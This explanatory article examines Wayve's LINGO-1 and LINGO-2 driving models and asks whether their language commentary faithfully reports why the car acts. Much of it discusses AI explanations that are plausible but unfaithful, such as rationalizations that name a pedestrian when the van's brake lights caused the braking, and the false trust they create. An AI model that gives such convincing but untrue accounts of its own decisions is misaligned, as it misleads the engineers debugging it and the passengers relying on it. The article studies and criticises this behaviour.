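# Wayve's LINGO-1 and LINGO-2: self-driving models that explain themselves in language

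## Wayve's learned driver and the case for explanations

LINGO-1 and LINGO-2 are research models from Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software. LINGO-1, which Wayve announced in September 2023, generates commentary on driving and answers questions about it. LINGO-2 followed in April 2024 and drove a car in central London while producing its commentary. Both address a standing objection to cars that learn to drive from data, which is that it is hard to find out why such a car did what it did. Whether a sentence like "slowing for the pedestrian" answers that objection depends on how the model produced it.

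### The company and its approach

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, two doctoral students in machine learning at Cambridge, founded Wayve in 2017. Most developers at the time split driving into components such as perception, mapping, planning and control, wrote much of the logic by hand and relied on detailed maps. Wayve chose end-to-end driving, in which one trained neural network turns sensor input into a driving plan, without hand-written driving rules in between. Kendall, now the chief executive, recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that people in the industry told him early on that the approach was unsafe and that nobody could understand what the network was doing.

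Wayve has since begun to commercialise its learned driver. It launched supervised autonomous rides with Uber in London on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Someone who orders an UberX may get an electric Ford running Wayve's software. They can switch to another car before it arrives, and can travel anywhere in London except the airports. Later that month, Wayve announced a production agreement with Mercedes-Benz. Popa (2026) notes in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that the deal covers driving assistance, due within two years, and that the person in the driver's seat remains responsible.

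Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late for a pedestrian. If its software is built from separate components, an engineer can check the log to see whether the perception software listed a pedestrian, at what distance, and whether the planning software applied the right rule. An end-to-end network may not contain such a list. Engineers can record every number inside it and replay the incident exactly, but the numbers are not labelled "pedestrian" or "safe gap". Kendall told Sequoia Capital that tools for understanding these networks have improved a great deal, and that calling them uninterpretable was fairer five or ten years ago. He also thinks it naive to expect anyone to "point to a single line of code" that caused an outcome.

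### A car slowing for a pedestrian

A car might be approaching a zebra crossing at about 30 km/h as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The network takes in the camera images and returns a trajectory, the series of future positions it plans for the car. If those positions are 4, 7, 9 and 10 metres ahead at successive half-seconds, the plan is to brake, because the car covers less distance in each interval.

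When engineers run the network on a recording of this scene, it works in open loop, meaning that its output does not move the car. Even if the network planned to drive straight over the crossing, the car in the video would still stop because a human braked. In closed loop, the output moves the car, on a road or in simulation, and so changes what the cameras record next. Braking late brings the pedestrian closer in the following frame, and one error can lead to another. Wayve's press release for LINGO-1, *Robot car talk*, introduced the model as an "open-loop driving commentator".

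Language models read and write sequences of tokens, units that can stand for text, part of an image or part of an action, such as the next position on the trajectory. Engineers can therefore use a single network for seeing, talking and driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA; Wayve writes VLAM) takes in images and text and produces text and actions. At the zebra crossing, it could produce the braking trajectory and the words "slowing for the pedestrian". The words may not give the reason for the braking, even though the same network produces both.

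Suppose a van in front of the car is also braking, and the network has learned to slow for brake lights, while the pedestrian has no effect on its plan. The commentary still reads "slowing for the pedestrian", and a passenger who sees the pedestrian is satisfied. This explanation is plausible, meaning that a person finds it convincing whether or not it is how the model decided. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the decision, so here it would have to mention the van. The difference does no harm on this street, but the next day, with a pedestrian and no van, the car may not stop. Nobody could have learned this from the commentary. An engineer would have had to erase the pedestrian or the van from the images and see which change altered the trajectory.

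### Explaining and rationalising

The idea of attaching written reasons to a learned driver goes back to *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018). They separated introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state and represent what caused its behaviour, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour after the fact. They thought rationalizations could help users accept the car but were less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

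Their system had two parts. A controller took in dashcam images and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. It used attention, a mechanism that gives each region of the image a weight, so that regions with no weight cannot influence the output. The researchers trained the controller first and froze it. Then they trained a second network to write a description ("the car slows down") and a reason ("because it is approaching an intersection"). The text therefore had no influence on the driving. To get influence in the other direction, from the driving to the text, they tried two designs. One passed the image regions that the controller had weighted straight to the text network. The other let the text network form its own attention map and added a penalty to its training whenever that map strayed from the controller's:

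$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t D_{KL}(\alpha^c_t \,\|\, \alpha^j_t)$$

Here $\alpha^c_t$ and $\alpha^j_t$ are the attention maps of the controller and the text network at time $t$, $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from the other, and $\lambda_a$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda_a = 0$ the penalty disappears, and the text network becomes a pure rationalizer. It still receives the video and the controller's commands, but it isn't trained to attend to the parts of the scene that the controller used. In one clip the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned networks' explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalizer's was that the car was turning right.

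Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the "ground truth" explanations in their training data were rationalizations. Paid online workers watched 77 hours of dashcam video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why, but none of them had driven the car. The text network therefore learned to write what an observer would find sensible, and only its link to the controller's attention encouraged it to reflect what the controller was using. That link was imperfect because a region can receive attention without affecting the controller's output. The researchers left the filtering of such regions to future work.

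They then asked human judges to rate the explanations for 250 video clips, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. The network with the attention penalty scored 66.0% (165 clips), the rationalizer 64.0% (160) and the network with the shared attention 62.4% (156). These differences are too small to rank the three. The judges could only compare each explanation with the scene, and by that measure a system built to rationalize did about as well as systems built to introspect. A high human rating therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

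### What Wayve wanted language for

Wayve's most prominent reason was public trust. In its press release, Wayve noted that critics called end-to-end networks black boxes and promised that LINGO-1 would help in "building public trust". In *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*, Prakash (2023) reports that Kendall described the problem as how to make a driving AI "safe, understandable, [and] relatable", and language as a powerful way to do it.

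The company also wanted a debugging tool. Its staff could ask the model "Why did you slow down?" and use the answer to find weaknesses in how it interpreted the scene. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall said regulators might also question the system about its reasoning. Language could also provide training data. Wayve trained LINGO-1 on commentary from its expert drivers and suggested that sources such as the Highway Code, the British rules of the road, could make retraining simpler. Kendall argues that text carries information that images alone do not, so a network develops better internal representations when it learns from both. Finally, passengers could use language to instruct the car. A passenger in a hurry could ask for a faster drive, as one would ask a chauffeur. Kendall said that people no longer need a PhD in robotics to understand the system.

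These benefits require different things of the text. If commentary improves training, the car will drive better, whether or not any single sentence is faithful. Instructions must change the trajectory, which anyone can check by giving one and watching the car. Debugging needs faithful explanations, because an engineer who reads "pedestrian" when the cause was the van's brake lights will look for the fault in the wrong place. Trust, awkwardly, may need only plausible explanations, and it is the one benefit that Kim and colleagues thought rationalizations could deliver.

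### Do explanations make passengers trust the car?

*LingoQA*, a paper by Wayve researchers (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), supports the trust claim with a poll commissioned by Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. SurveyUSA questioned 1,200 American adults between 27 February and 5 March 2020. Sixty per cent said they would trust autonomous vehicles more if they better understood how the technology worked, and 23 per cent said they would not. The paper concludes that developers must explain these systems in a form people can interpret, such as language.

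This poll answer is people's prediction of their own reactions. It is decent evidence that many felt ignorant about the technology and minded it, but it cannot show that their trust would rise. The question was also about how the technology works in general, which a leaflet could explain as well as a running commentary. In the same PAVE poll, nearly as many respondents favoured other remedies, with 58% saying a ride would increase their trust and 54% saying the same of a government approval like a driving licence. A smaller 2024 study, *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, found a similar mixture among 41 participants, who said that repeated good experiences would build their trust, while many thought explanations would help too.

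Experiments test the claim more directly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short simulated drives in which the car always drove well. Each person watched nine scenarios three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time, given on the dashboard and over the speaker. In the accurate version, the car said it was "braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong, and the car announced a merge to the right while it was slowing down. Participants rated each drive from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control.

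| Kaufman and colleagues: average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the driving fell by well over a quarter when only the stated reason was wrong, even though the driving was the same. Among explanations that misdescribed the action, those that would have caused a crash if followed lowered confidence more. The participants were young (average age 23.6) and watched videos, so the exact figures may not apply to passengers in a real car, but the direction of the effect was very consistent across scenarios.

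In a second experiment, reported in *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 participants took three drives of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. One drive had vague explanations, which hid any perception errors by using general terms such as "road users" and "vehicles". Another had specific explanations, of which 1 of 22 was wrong, and the third had specific explanations of which 12 of 24 were wrong. Again the errors never affected the driving. On a seven-point scale, perceived safety averaged 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with mostly correct specific ones and 3.86 when half were wrong. Anxiety averaged 2.81, 2.79 and 3.93 respectively. The vague explanations reassured people about as well as the specific, mostly correct ones, so a company could keep its passengers calm by making the commentary less informative.

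Neither experiment included a drive without explanations, so they show that a visibly wrong explanation does harm compared with a correct one, but not whether a correct one is better than none. The literature is divided on that question. *From Black Box to Transparency* describes research in which users trusted black-box systems highly and explanations did not significantly change their behaviour, as well as other work that treats transparency as essential in safety-critical uses. *Information vs situation* describes a virtual-reality study whose participants were more willing to try a real autonomous vehicle after using a more informative interface. Wayve's claim about trust is therefore possible but unproven, and it depends on the explanations being correct in ways that passengers can see.

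The errors in both experiments were also easy to spot, since anyone looking at the road could tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. An explanation that named a pedestrian who was really there would have passed as accurate even if the car had been responding to a van's brake lights. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote even the accurate explanations, so none came from a driving network. Participants still drew conclusions about the driver. After the mostly correct drive in the simulator, one of Omeiza and colleagues' participants "felt safe that the vehicle understood the road", based on text that the researchers had edited beforehand.

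More trust is not a benefit in itself. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 review, defines trust as road users' subjective evaluation of the vehicle's ability to drive safely, and that evaluation can be too high or too low. According to *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, too little trust leads people to reject or underuse a good system, and too much leads to overreliance or misuse. Too much trust matters most where a human has to catch the car's mistakes, as the driver of a Mercedes with Wayve's assistance will have to. If fluent commentary persuades drivers that the car sees everything, they have less reason to watch the road.

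Research outside driving suggests that explanations can push people this way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers a user accepts as correct that are wrong. If someone accepts 40 answers and 10 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. Users accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high with one type of explanation that argued for the answer, and lowest when users saw the points for and against. Judging one answer on a screen differs from sitting through a drive, but the measure is easy to adapt as the share of manoeuvres a passenger thought safe that were unsafe.

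Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations damaged confidence in driving that was always good. The participants' reaction was understandable, though. If a car's explanations are faithful, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the driving system has misread the road, and a passenger should worry. But if the text comes from a process with little connection to the steering, then the text, right or wrong, reveals almost nothing about the driving.

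## LINGO-1 and LingoQA: commentary and answers about driving

LINGO-1 took in video of a drive, along with any question the user typed, and produced text. It was not connected to the network that drove Wayve's cars, so its answer to a question like "Why did you stop?" described driving it had not controlled.

### How drivers' commentary became training data

Wayve's expert drivers, some of them former driving instructors, talked aloud as they drove. *This driverless car company is using chatbots to make its vehicles smarter* (Heaven, 2023) reports that they explained why they sped up or slowed down and which hazards they had noticed. Wayve matched their speech to the camera video and to a second-by-second record of the car's actions. If a driver brakes at a zebra crossing and remarks that a pedestrian is stepping out, the video, the braking and the remark form a training example. The model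 learns to write similar remarks for similar scenes.

These remarks are better evidence about driving than the explanations Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues collected in 2018 from people who had only watched the videos. Wayve's drivers knew roughly why they had braked and said so at the time. But they were explaining their own driving, and an end-to-end network might brake in the same street for a different reason. LINGO-1 would not learn to mention that reason from the drivers' commentary.

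Kendall demonstrated the model to Heaven on footage from one of Wayve's Jaguars, jumping to a random point in the video and typing questions. When he asked about hazards, LINGO-1 pointed out a school on the left. When he asked why the car had stopped, it answered that the traffic light was red. It also gave the number of storeys in a nearby building, which Kendall said Wayve had never trained it to do. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, asked hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if the light were green, and got a very precise answer "almost every time". Checking whether such answers matched what the car would do would have required a test on the driving network itself.

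Other researchers were more doubtful. Lerrel Pinto of New York University liked the explanations but wondered what happens when the model makes things up. Upol Ehsan, who studies AI explanations at Georgia Tech, called large language models "great bullshitters".

### The 60% figure and the limits Wayve admitted

Kendall told Prakash that LINGO-1 was about 60% as accurate as humans, and that this figure had doubled in the last month. The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* attributes the improvement to changes in the model's architecture and training data, and describes the figure as 60% of the accuracy of "human drivers". The figure must refer to LINGO-1's answers, not its driving, because the model produced only text. It is also relative to people's accuracy, so if people answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly, a model 60% as accurate would answer 57 correctly.

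Wayve acknowledged several weaknesses in LINGO-1. It had trained the model only on data from London and the rest of the UK. The model sometimes gave wrong answers, although Wayve thought it had an advantage over an ordinary language model because it could refer to real video. LINGO-1 also needed to handle longer stretches of video, since a few seconds of footage may not show whether a stationary van is parked or waiting in traffic. Wayve had not yet integrated the model into the car's closed loop.

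### "Show and tell"

In November 2023 Wayve added referential segmentation to LINGO-1, which lets the model mark the part of an image that a phrase refers to. *Wayve adds referential segmentation 'show and tell' capability to LINGO-1 VLAM* (James, 2023) describes a night-time example in which LINGO-1 confirmed that it was dark and then highlighted possible hazards. Wayve extended the model's architecture and trained it on driving data so that it could write an answer and mark the objects at the same time. The company presented this as a way to cross-check the text and reduce hallucinations, or statements about things that are not there.

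The marks let a viewer check that an object mentioned in the answer exists and that the model has tied the word to the right part of the image. If the answer mentions a pedestrian but the highlight covers a lamp post, the viewer can see that something has gone wrong.

The highlights can't show that the pedestrian had any effect on the car. Wayve described them as LINGO-1's focus of attention, but LINGO-1 was commenting on the driving, not controlling the car. The attention map in the 2018 system came from the controller itself.

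### What LINGO-1 could explain

Wayve claimed in a press release that LINGO-1 "can explain the reasoning behind driving actions", and that users could ask which factors "affected its driving decisions". Wayve later stated that actual driving decisions did not inform LINGO-1's observations. If that is right, LINGO-1's explanations could be plausible, but nothing in the system made them reflect the actual reasons for those decisions.

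Specialists would have understood from the term "open-loop" in the press release that LINGO-1 did not drive, but other readers could easily miss this. Heaven's article opens with the news that Wayve "can now interrogate its vehicles". The Decoder described LINGO-1 as inserting textual logic between perception and action, although its article also listed closed-loop integration as a remaining challenge.

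LINGO-1 may still have had some value for debugging. Heaven describes it as a hybrid of Wayve's existing self-driving software and a language model. If the two shared some vision components, a wrong answer about a cyclist could point to a weakness in how the driving software perceives cyclists. But an engineer could not tell from the answer what the driving network had done about the cyclist.

### LingoQA: where the reasons came from

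Marcu and colleagues at Wayve published much more detail about LingoQA, their dataset and test for visual question answering about driving. It contains 28,000 four-second video clips, with five frames from each, and about 420,000 question-answer pairs. They built the training data in two parts.

The "action" part covers about 24,500 clips in which the car's behaviour changed, for instance because it slowed down or changed lanes. Driving operators had labelled these events with short notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The researchers added information about traffic lights, nearby vehicles, weather, speed and steering. From this they wrote prompts containing the action, its justification, some example questions and hints for the answers. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then rephrased the questions, answered them and added more. The operator's note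 could become the question "Why are you stopping?" with the answer "I am stopping because a pedestrian is on the zebra crossing." (Marcu and colleagues give two totals for this part, 167,774 pairs and about 267,800, and only the second fits the size of the whole dataset.)

No one in this process examined why a driving network had acted. The speed and steering data record what the car did. The operator's "should stop" is a judgement about what a driver ought to do in that situation, and GPT-3.5 rewrote it as a first-person reason. A model trained on these pairs learns the reasons people give for driving actions, phrased as if the car were speaking.

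The "scenery" part mainly covers perception. Annotators went through three half-hour drives second by second, noting what the driver was doing and why, along with vehicles, pedestrians, road features and weather. GPT-4 then generated about 43 question-answer pairs per clip from these notes.

For the test, people wrote 500 questions about 100 further clips. More than 20 evaluators answered them, and each question has two reference answers. Where the answers disagreed in meaning, the researchers collected two more and went with the majority, keeping as much variety in the wording as they could.

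### How Lingo-Judge scores an answer

Free-form answers are hard to mark automatically. Older metrics count overlapping words, so they can give high marks to "The traffic lights are showing red" when the reference is "The traffic lights are showing green". Marcu and colleagues instead trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It reads the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, but does not see the video. The score for a question is

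$$S = \max_{j \in \{0,1\}} F(\text{answer}, \text{reference}_j)$$

where $F$ is Lingo-Judge's estimate. Suppose the question is "Why are you slowing down?" and the references are "A pedestrian is on the crossing" and "Someone is crossing and the van ahead has braked". The answer "I am slowing for the pedestrian" might get 0.95 against the first and 0.70 against the second, so its score is 0.95 and it counts as correct. "The light is red" might get 0.05 and 0.04, and would count as wrong. A model's result is the percentage of the 500 questions it gets right. If the car had really slowed only because of the van, the pedestrian answer would still score 0.95.

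Lingo-Judge agreed with human verdicts on 95% of held-out answers. Its ranking across 15 models and two groups of people also closely matched the human ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order). It is less reliable on answers written in an unfamiliar style. People accepted only 17.7% of the answers from FUYU, a model that wrote at length, while Lingo-Judge accepted 45.4%. Another question asked whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, and the reference answer was that there was no zebra crossing. Lingo-Judge wrongly accepted the answer that no vehicles had stopped "at the zebra crossing", with a probability of 0.93.

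### The original results

Marcu and colleagues also built a baseline model for others to compare against. It converts five frames from the front camera into tokens and passes them, with the question, to Vicuna, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The baseline receives no planned trajectory. Marcu and colleagues do not identify it as LINGO-1, and a score close to Kendall's 60% is no reason to treat the two as the same model.

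| Who or what answered | Input besides the question | Lingo-Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 96.6% |
| People | One frame | 81.8% |
| Wayve's baseline | Five frames | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time | Five frames | 59.6% |
| Wayve's baseline | One frame | 57.0% |
| Vicuna, trained on LingoQA | None | 38.8% |
| Wayve's baseline, not trained on LingoQA | Five frames | 33.6% |

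The gap between the baseline and GPT-4V is only six questions out of 500. Vicuna, which was given only text, still got 194 right, against 304 for the baseline. Lenient marking may account for some of these, but many driving questions have a likely answer. If a car has stopped and someone asks why, "the light is red" is a good guess. Vicuna also beat the version of the baseline that was given the video but not trained on LingoQA, so training on Wayve's question-answer pairs helped more on this test than video of the road did.

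The 38.8% covers every kind of question, so it doesn't show how many of the justifications a model could guess. It still makes a correct answer weak evidence that the model used the video, and even weaker evidence of what caused the car's actions. Marcu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test driving decisions. The people who scored 96.6% only had to watch the clips, and a model could also get full marks just by observing someone else's driving well.

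### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now well out of date. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) introduced UniVLT, a transport model that scored 69.0%, 1.2 points above ReCogDrive, a driving model from 2025. The highest score found is 79.4%, from a 4-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. That is 17 points below the human score.

The Qwen Team found that Lingo-Judge marked "leniently and inconsistently", and used one of its own language models as a stricter judge for its main comparison. Under that judge, Qwen-Drive-1.0 scored 77.8%. Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose model it was built from, scored 70.4% without the extra driving training. Alpamayo-1.5, a 10-billion-parameter Nvidia model that plans trajectories, scored 64.0%. Differences in the expected input format may account for part of the gap between Qwen3.5-4B and Alpamayo-1.5, but a model can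 evidently do well on LingoQA without being trained to drive.

The Qwen Team also ran a harder test, in which a model had to name both the key objects in a scene and the right driving decision. Qwen3.5-4B did both in 2.6% of cases and Qwen-Drive-1.0 in 41.3%. The comparison favors Qwen-Drive-1.0 because it had trained on explanations of the same type. But Qwen3.5-4B's low score suggests that a model can answer most LingoQA questions and still be poor at linking a decision to its cause in the form the test requires.

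Models also still guess. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on LingoQA. It scored 70% with the full video and 62.6% with only the last frame. When they added a driving model's notes on the earlier frames to the last frame, well-organised notes raised the score to 67%, but repetitive notes lowered it to 60.4%. For one question about the colour of the traffic lights, the notes kept repeating that the car had stopped, and GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly inferred that the light was red. Inferring the usual reason for a car's behaviour in this way can also produce plausible but unfaithful explanations.

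A model can also lose much of its ability to answer questions about the road with little difference in how it drives. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) removed 24% of Alpamayo-1.5's parameters, using several methods to choose which ones to cut. Their own method kept 94% of the original LingoQA score, and every other method kept far less. Yet the strongest of the other methods left the model driving about as well as theirs did.

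## LINGO-2: one model that drives and comments

LINGO-2 both drove the car and commented on the driving, whereas LINGO-1 had only commented on driving it did not control. The network that wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" had therefore also planned the slowing. Wayve announced LINGO-2 on 17 April 2024, and Wood (2024) reported in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* that it was the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

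### From camera images to a trajectory

Wayve describes the design in a post on its website, *LINGO-2: Driving with Natural Language*. A vision model converts the camera frames into tokens. An auto-regressive language model takes these tokens, along with the route, the car's current speed and the speed limit, and predicts both a trajectory and commentary. It produces one token at a time, each based partly on the tokens it has already produced. The car's controller then turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

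At the zebra crossing, the input would be the images of the pedestrian and the van, a route that goes straight on, a speed of 30 km/h and the local speed limit. The output would be a braking trajectory and a sentence. Only the trajectory reaches the controller, so if the model planned to brake but wrote "turning left", the car would still brake in a straight line. But because a single network produces both outputs, it can use whichever comes first when it produces the second.

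### Which comes first, the words or the driving?

In normal driving, LINGO-2's commentary presumably follows the action. This is an inference from Wayve's post, which describes swapping the order of text and action to let an instruction steer the car, so that the text comes first and acts as a prompt. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* also puts the trajectory before the commentary, but it summarises Wayve's description, so it is not independent evidence.

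The two orders can be written as

$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{scene}) \cdot p(\text{text} \mid \text{action}, \text{scene})$$

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{scene}) \cdot p(\text{action} \mid \text{text}, \text{scene})$$

where $p(a \mid b)$ is the probability of $a$ given $b$, and "scene" stands for the images, route, speed and speed limit. Mathematically, both products can describe the same set of likely pairs of actions and sentences. They differ in what an explanation can be.

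When the action comes first, the trajectory is fixed before the model writes a word, so the sentence cannot have caused it. The sentence can still be faithful, as when a driver brakes and then correctly says why. But training may not encourage faithfulness. If LINGO-2 learned from human commentary, as LINGO-1 did, it could write the usual remark about the pedestrian from the image and the trajectory alone, even if the van's brake lights had caused the trajectory. The rationalizer that Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built in 2018 worked from much the same information.

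When the text comes first, "slowing for the pedestrian" is part of the input from which the model predicts the trajectory. The words can then influence the driving, but they have no effect if $p(\text{action} \mid \text{text}, \text{scene})$ is the same whatever the text. Suppose the model brakes with a probability of 90% after writing about the pedestrian. An engineer could replace the sentence with "the road is clear" and run the model again on the same images. If the probability fell to 40%, the change in wording would have had a large effect. But the word "slowing" might account for the whole drop, so the engineer would also have to change the reason while keeping the stated action the same.

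Text that influences driving also brings a risk. A car that brakes less because it has wrongly written "the road is clear" is more dangerous than one whose commentary doesn't affect its driving. Instructions bring a similar risk, and a passenger who says "carry on" should not be able to make the car hit a pedestrian.

The distinction is less sharp over a whole drive. If earlier commentary stays in the model's input, a sentence that came too late to affect one trajectory could still affect the next.

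### One road drive and a set of simulated examples

Wayve demonstrated LINGO-2 on the road in central London, where the model controlled the car and produced commentary while driving. IoT World Today reported that it followed a route, changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights. This is good evidence that one network can drive in real traffic and produce commentary at the same time. A viewer could compare the commentary with the street and the car's actions, but could not tell what had produced the trajectory.

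The published examples of instructions and questions came from Ghost Gym, Wayve's simulator. *Wayve launches Prism-1 for advanced autonomous driving simulations* (Wood, 2024) describes it as a closed-loop neural simulator introduced in December 2023. Neural simulators use trained networks to generate the images a car's cameras would record. In June 2024 Wayve added Prism-1, which reconstructs moving scenes from video and widens the range of situations Ghost Gym can simulate.

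In Ghost Gym, Wayve gave LINGO-2 written instructions at a junction, near a bus and on a residential street. It also asked the model about a traffic light, a cyclist and the weather. The instructions are more informative than the questions because the text comes before the action, so anyone can see whether the car follows it. They show that language could change LINGO-2's trajectory in those scenes, but not how often it would, since Wayve chose which examples to publish. They also don't show that LINGO-2's own commentary affects its driving, because in normal driving it probably comes after the action.

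The press release, which Automotive World carried as *Driving with Language*, presents LINGO-2 as a model that helps "explain and determine" driving behaviour. Wayve published examples of LINGO-2 explaining its driving both on real roads and in a simulator, but its examples of people directing the car with words all came from the simulator.

It also left out the model's size, how far it had driven, how often a human had to intervene and how often the commentary was wrong. The number of interventions matters because, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the law required safety drivers in Wayve's cars in London. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether adding language made the driving better or worse. Later researchers have had little more information. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists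 no publication venue for LINGO-2 and identifies its components only as Wayve's own vision and VLA models.

Wayve did acknowledge the central gap. Its post stated that the match between LINGO-2's explanations and its decisions still had to be quantified.

### SimLingo: teaching a model to act on words

A year later, Wayve researchers returned to the link between language and driving in *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a smaller model that drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Katrin Renz, of the University of Tübingen, did the work as an intern at Wayve. Her three co-authors worked for the company and had also helped write *LingoQA*. SimLingo is a separate model from LINGO-2. It is built on an open model with about a billion parameters, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

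Renz and colleagues began with a problem that LingoQA had also left open: a model might correctly report a red light while planning a trajectory that accelerates through it. They argue that a model provides causal evidence of understanding language only when its actions change in response to words.

SimLingo takes in a camera image, the car's speed and either the next points on the route or a command such as "turn left". It normally writes what the car should do and why, then uses that commentary as an additional input when it predicts the trajectory.

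In SimLingo's training data, a rule-based program drove the simulated car and set its speed according to a "leading object", such as a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian or a red light. Renz and colleagues looked up this object and built each explanation around it. If the program had slowed for a van, the explanation named the van, even with a pedestrian in plain view. The explanations therefore largely gave the real cause of the car's speed, which nobody could guarantee for the remarks of Wayve's drivers or the operators' notes in LingoQA. SimLingo learned to imitate both the driving and the explanations, but it could still have learned to drive from cues in the image other than the leading object.

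The researchers developed Action Dreaming to make the model respond to instructions. If a recording of the car braking at a red light is later labelled "slow down", a model can learn to brake there from the image alone. Renz and colleagues instead took a recorded moment and calculated several possible futures for the car, each paired with a matching instruction. The car might speed up, slow down, change lanes or drive into a traffic cone, while the other road users moved as they had in the recording. Because the image was the same every time, the model could predict the right trajectory only by using the instruction. The method is called "dreaming" because the car never carried out these trajectories. A flag in the prompt set whether the model should follow every instruction or refuse unsafe ones.

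On scenes from a simulated town excluded from this training, Action Dreaming raised the success rate from 28% to 73%, according to the paper's text, although the paper's category scores for the comparison model average 24.5%. That model had learned only CARLA's standard navigation commands and succeeded at just 3% of the lane changes. The test was open-loop, and its rules were fairly lenient. For example, a lane change counted as a success if the planned path ended closer to the requested position than to the original one.

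The closed-loop driving tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. The driving score is the percentage of a route completed, reduced for each infraction, so a car that finishes but runs one red light scores 70. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

| Renz and colleagues: version of SimLingo | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, writing commentary before acting | 85.1 ± 1.0 | 67.3% ± 2.1 |
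| Full model, with no commentary while driving | 84.4 ± 1.8 | 64.8% ± 2.4 |
| Trained without Action Dreaming | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 64.9% ± 2.2 |
| Trained only to drive | 84.7 ± 1.5 | 64.7% ± 3.2 |

All four did far better than the earlier systems in the comparison, the best of which scored about 64. But the differences between them are within or close to the variation between training runs. Language did not harm the driving, and it did little to improve it. (The paper's abstract also credits SimLingo with winning the 2024 CARLA challenge, but the researchers had entered an earlier version without language.)

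The top two rows are the most relevant to explanations. SimLingo's commentary could influence its trajectory, and the reasons it learned from were better than most. Yet the model drove about as well without writing commentary, and Renz and colleagues reported no statistically significant benefit from it. They suspect that a benefit would require training data and methods designed for it. The comparison doesn't rule out that individual sentences changed trajectories, because helpful and harmful changes could have offset each other. Testing this would require altering the sentences and checking whether the trajectories change.

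### An outside test of SimLingo

Researchers outside Wayve have since tested how well SimLingo follows instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, in separate runs from the same starting situation. A car that always turns left would succeed on one of them without using the words, so the researchers counted both single successes and pairs in which the model carried out both instructions.

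In CARLA they used 64 such pairs, each in three wordings, for a total of 384 runs. SimLingo succeeded in 30 of them, or 7.8%. In 26 of those 30, it failed the opposite instruction, so it completed both instructions in only 2 of the 192 pairs, counting each wording separately. None of the other models completed more than two pairs. Wording also mattered. SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 instructions in at least one wording, but failed nine of those 15 in another.

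The fall from 73% to 7.8% is largely due to a stricter definition of success. In Action Dreaming, the model only had to plan roughly the right trajectory, while You and colleagues required the car to complete the whole task safely. Some tasks were also very different from anything in SimLingo's instruction training, such as parking in a numbered space or visiting two spaces in order. SimLingo carried out part of an instruction much more often than all of it. Under looser criteria, it passed 48.7% of the runs and 35.9% of the pairs, the best results of any model in the CARLA test.

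You et al. also ran 30 pairs in simulations reconstructed from recordings of real roads. SimLingo completed one, driving the same stretch at 3–7 km/h and then at 8–12 km/h as instructed. The other seven models completed none.

We can't assume these results apply to LINGO-2, which was trained differently and may have been much larger. But they show that a few successful instructions reveal little about reliability. Someone could have made 30 videos of SimLingo following instructions correctly, and in 26 of them it would have failed if the passenger had asked for the alternative.

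### Language in Wayve's later systems

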